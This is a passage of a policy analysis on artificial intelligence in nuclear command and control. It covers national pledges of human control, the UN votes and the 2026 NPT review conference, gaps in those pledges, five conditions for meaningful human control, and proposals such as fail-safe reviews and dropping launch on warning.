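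McGuire thinks Russia turned to automation because it doesn't trust its own people to carry out a nuclear order. That explanation doesn't fit Perimeter well, because the system's designers left the last step to a crew in a bunker. Fear of losing the leadership in a first strike is a better explanation.

The best evidence on China is the procurement study that Singer cites, which found no requests related to nuclear decisions. China is therefore unlikely to have openly bought a computer for launch decisions, but the study can't rule out a secret programme. A contract for general sensor fusion also might not mention nuclear weapons, even if early-warning crews later used the product.

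The Arms Control Association writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI tools into their nuclear command systems. Contracts and official statements support this for the United States, but for Russia and China it is mostly an inference from their wider military use of AI and their rivalry with Washington. The inference may well be right, but it doesn't show which tasks the software performs.

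Even less is public about the other six nuclear-armed states. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use.

### Seven states out of nine

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official promises. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their wording.

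| Who | When | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control by political leaders |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
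| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress | Defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution |
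| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Weapons in general |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
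| Russia | May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters (unofficial translation) | Unclear |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |

The seven states are the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), plus India and Pakistan. The Association lists no promise by North Korea or by Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow orders given in advance, with no computer involved.

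Seven is a generous count because the promises differ so much. Pakistan, for example, supports a principle and urges others to endorse it, but does not directly describe its own procedures. But it also endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which repeats the wording about "informing and executing". According to the Association's record, only four states (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan) have accepted language that covers the information a leader receives.

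The American promise remains in place under a new president, but the Trump administration's version of May 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to", perhaps only to save words. A literal reading of the shorter text might allow a single person somewhere in the process to count as the human in the loop.

The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 is narrower. Vaddi says the US government had sought it for a couple of years. He considers it a success by the standards of US–China arms control that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, though he doesn't call it an agreement.

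In December 2024 Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". But it opposed using some of other governments' terms, such as "meaningful human control", in international agreements because international law doesn't define them. That complaint is fair, though Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer.

The American law is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The first half states Congress's view that AI could help protect communications and early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, with care taken not to expose critical systems. The second half sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the way weapons work, the checks that an order is genuine, and human action in carrying out the order. The section sets no penalty and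 requires no report, so Congress would have to learn of a breach some other way.

### The UN votes, the NPT conference and the Rome appeal

In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The general resolution passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the one on nuclear command passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

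The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine states that voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so none of the seven states that had promised human control supported the resolution.

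This doesn't prove that their promises are insincere. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as "the only absolute guarantee" against their use, which is hard for a state that relies on deterrence to accept. But the resolution covers the whole command system, including the software that handles warnings, and most national promises don't clearly cover all of that.

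General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, but Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, value this one as a platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. In June 2026 governments and campaign groups met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, it was the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive.

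The 2026 conference to review the NPT was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball reports that the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations. But the United States and Russia repeated their promises of human control in national reports for the conference, and France referred to its 2022 promise. A government can change a national report without anyone else's consent, so these promises have no more legal force than before.

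In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome calling on governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. The appeal may put pressure on governments, but no state has to follow it.

As of July 2026, the main nuclear-armed states had no active talks on putting human control into practice, according to the Association's list of promises. Its magazine reported in November that the nuclear-weapon states had consulted each other, which gives them at least an opening to discuss what they mean by human control.

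### What the promises leave open

Suppose software combines the sensor data, estimates a 99.9% chance of an attack and lists three responses, with one marked as best. The president reads the list for a minute and approves the marked one. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and the Indian promise, because a person made the decision. The American wording about "informing" the president is stricter, but an officer who simply read the software's assessment aloud might satisfy it too.

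The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) also says it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they can't keep up without it.

Another gap concerns what happens after the first order. McGuire insists that a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects that AI might make many of the decisions that follow, possibly including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a future president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. The Biden–Xi statement might permit that. Vaddi thinks that section 1638 goes further, because "positive human actions in execution" suggests that a commander must also take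 part in carrying out the order. A system that kept working through a strike plan after the president wanted to stop would violate the American promise to keep a person in decisions to *terminate* nuclear use.

Sceptics can reasonably say that these promises give up little, because no leader would want to hand over the decision anyway. McGuire's account of how the American promise began supports that view. When he suggested it at the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon officials thought it strange and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. The sentence got into the government's nuclear review almost because those officials had more pressing concerns. McGuire himself sees little disadvantage in leaving the decision to a human president, since it requires only a few very stressful minutes.

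The sceptics are mostly right about states that feel secure. But the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an automated threat might give a government some extra leverage, and a leader who fears a first strike on the capital has another reason to automate. Such a leader would sacrifice something real by promising not to. North Korea, probably the clearest case, has made no such promise.

A promise that is easy to keep can still be useful if officials have to defend it. During a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, a Pentagon spokesperson repeated that a human must stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Limiting how software filters warnings or ranks options would be much harder for armed forces, because they want those tools. The promises are vaguest about these uses. In 2023, the United States proposed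 including the wording about "informing" decisions in a set of voluntary guidelines on military AI, but the current version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Five conditions for human control

According to Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), states need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. They have not agreed on a list of these safeguards, but the false alarms, the experiments and the wartime mistakes suggest five conditions.

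| Condition | What a government could check at home | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Minutes left after the second sensor reports, in unannounced exercises | Missile locations and flight times |
| Evidence independent of the AI | Whether crews notice a false attack that testers feed only to the software | Almost nothing without access to the network |
| Authority to refuse | Written rules, and the later careers of officers who rejected the software's assessment | The published rules |
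| Training that includes AI failure | How often crews follow false alarms or dismiss real attacks in drills | Only the figures the other side shares |
| A record that can be audited | Whether logs show what the software reported, what people saw and what they decided | Whether anyone has altered a log since its owner registered it |

The total time before the deadline is a poor measure of whether a leader has enough time to decide, because the most useful minutes come after the radar check. Blair's timeline has only about two such minutes, and a faster first briefing would not add any. Exercises could show whether presidents, or the officials who stand in for them, usually decide before the radars have reported, in which case the second sensor isn't protecting anyone.

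Independent evidence has to reach someone who can use it. Officers recognized the American alarm of November 1979 as false within about a minute because they had direct feeds from the sensors. As the amount of data grows, people may no longer be able to read the raw feeds in time. A simple rule-based program could then serve as the second source if it used a different sensor and a separate line to the command post.

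In the United States, the authority to refuse matters most before the president gives an order, because nobody can overrule the order afterwards. A warning officer must be free to report "no confidence" when the software shows high confidence. Written permission may not be enough, since the KGB officers in London sent Moscow alarming reports even though they doubted that an attack was coming. An inspector could check whether officers who rejected the software's assessment later missed promotions, although there might be too few of them to reveal a pattern. The drawback is that the same freedom lets an officer dismiss a warning of a real attack.

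Training is the easiest condition to measure. If 29 crews each faced one false alarm from the software in a drill and none followed it, testers could be about 95% confident that fewer than one crew in ten would follow it under the same conditions. The drills would also need to include simulated attacks that the software missed, or crews could pass by always distrusting it. Even good results would somewhat overstate how well crews would do in a real crisis, because crews who know they are in a drill may expect a trick.

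Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of its smaller computer errors, so it could not study them. A useful log would identify the software version and mark which parts of the leader's briefing came from a model. That would address Shanahan's fear that a model's summary could reach the president's advisers unlabeled.

A state could also let a rival check later that nobody had rewritten a log. It would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. After an incident, the state could show the log to the rival, who would recompute the code and compare it with the published one. A match would prove that the file was unchanged, but not that it was accurate or complete. Many governments would refuse to show the log because it could reveal how to fool their sensors.

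A rival could therefore verify very little of this, so a treaty requiring all five conditions would rest largely on trust. A government would still benefit from meeting them even if its rivals did not, because its own false alarm could start a war that destroyed it.

### What the proposals would change

Fail-safe reviews are the easiest proposal to start with because a state can conduct one alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as thorough, independent and regular checks on how well a state guards its nuclear weapons and related systems against accidental, unintended or unauthorized use. It wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct them with AI in mind. Reviewers of older systems could assume that the systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but these assumptions may not hold for AI.

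A good review might find the kind of fault that caused the June 1980 alarm, such as a routine test message in the same format as an attack warning. It could also check the five conditions. But a later software update could make its findings out of date, so reviewers would need the power to require new tests after each important change. Their independence would matter most when the findings were embarrassing.

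Kimball proposes stricter limits. He wants AI that assists early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority, and he would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or adapting them during a war. Physical separation would prevent software from triggering a launch directly, but it would not stop a mistaken assessment from reaching the president by telephone, which is the more likely danger in a system like the American one.

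The ban on AI in targeting would change more, because it would keep software from shaping the list of options. It could also rule out a benefit, since Vaddi thinks AI could help planners recognise that a target no longer matters or that another weapon has already destroyed it, which might mean fewer nuclear strikes. A narrower rule could let software recommend removing targets but require people to propose every addition. Outsiders would find this rule hard to verify, like any limit on code, but a state could enforce it in its own planning offices.

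A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would be a mistake. McGuire calls the idea "profoundly wrong" because he expects large benefits for detection and early warning. He may be too confident about their size, but a program that correctly rules out false tracks makes a mistaken launch less likely, provided the state using it doesn't start acting on less evidence. States would find it easier to accept Kimball's proposal that they regularly report their use of AI to a standing group of experts. The experts could not inspect the systems, so the reports would mainly be useful for comparing what governments say.

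The Institute for Security and Technology is working on CATALINK, which *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes as a resilient global communications system to prevent conflict or escalation. A link that survived damage and cyberattacks could let a leader explain an accident or a strike on the wrong target. It would be less useful in the seven minutes after a missile warning. A government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it, so a denial would be weak evidence.

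Such links are more valuable earlier, when a government can announce a test or explain why its forces have raised their alert. The message still has to reach the right people. Norway announced its January 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian warning crews.

Kimball also proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their numbers of long-range launchers. He estimates that the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France about 96 together. Satellites could verify a freeze much more easily than a limit on software. A freeze might slow an arms race, but it wouldn't give a president more time to judge a warning.

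Dropping launch on warning would give the president far more time. If a president planned to decide only after nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack, a false alarm would lead to more checking and perhaps some bombers in the air, but not to a launch. This would protect against false alarms caused by a bad algorithm, a faulty chip or an officer's mistake. Kimball combines the proposal with a broader case against nuclear deterrence, but a government can adopt it while keeping its deterrent, as long as enough weapons and communications would survive an attack.

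The risk is that a real attack could destroy silo-based missiles and perhaps kill the leadership before anyone responded. The United States can bear that risk better than most because it has submarines at sea and airborne command posts. A state with a small force near its enemy's missiles might not be able to, and AI that made submarines easier to find would weaken the case for the change even in the United States. Retiring silo-based missiles would make the change easier to believe, since other countries can use satellites to check that a silo is empty. A leader who had changed only the written policy could reverse it during a crisis without anyone outside the government knowing.
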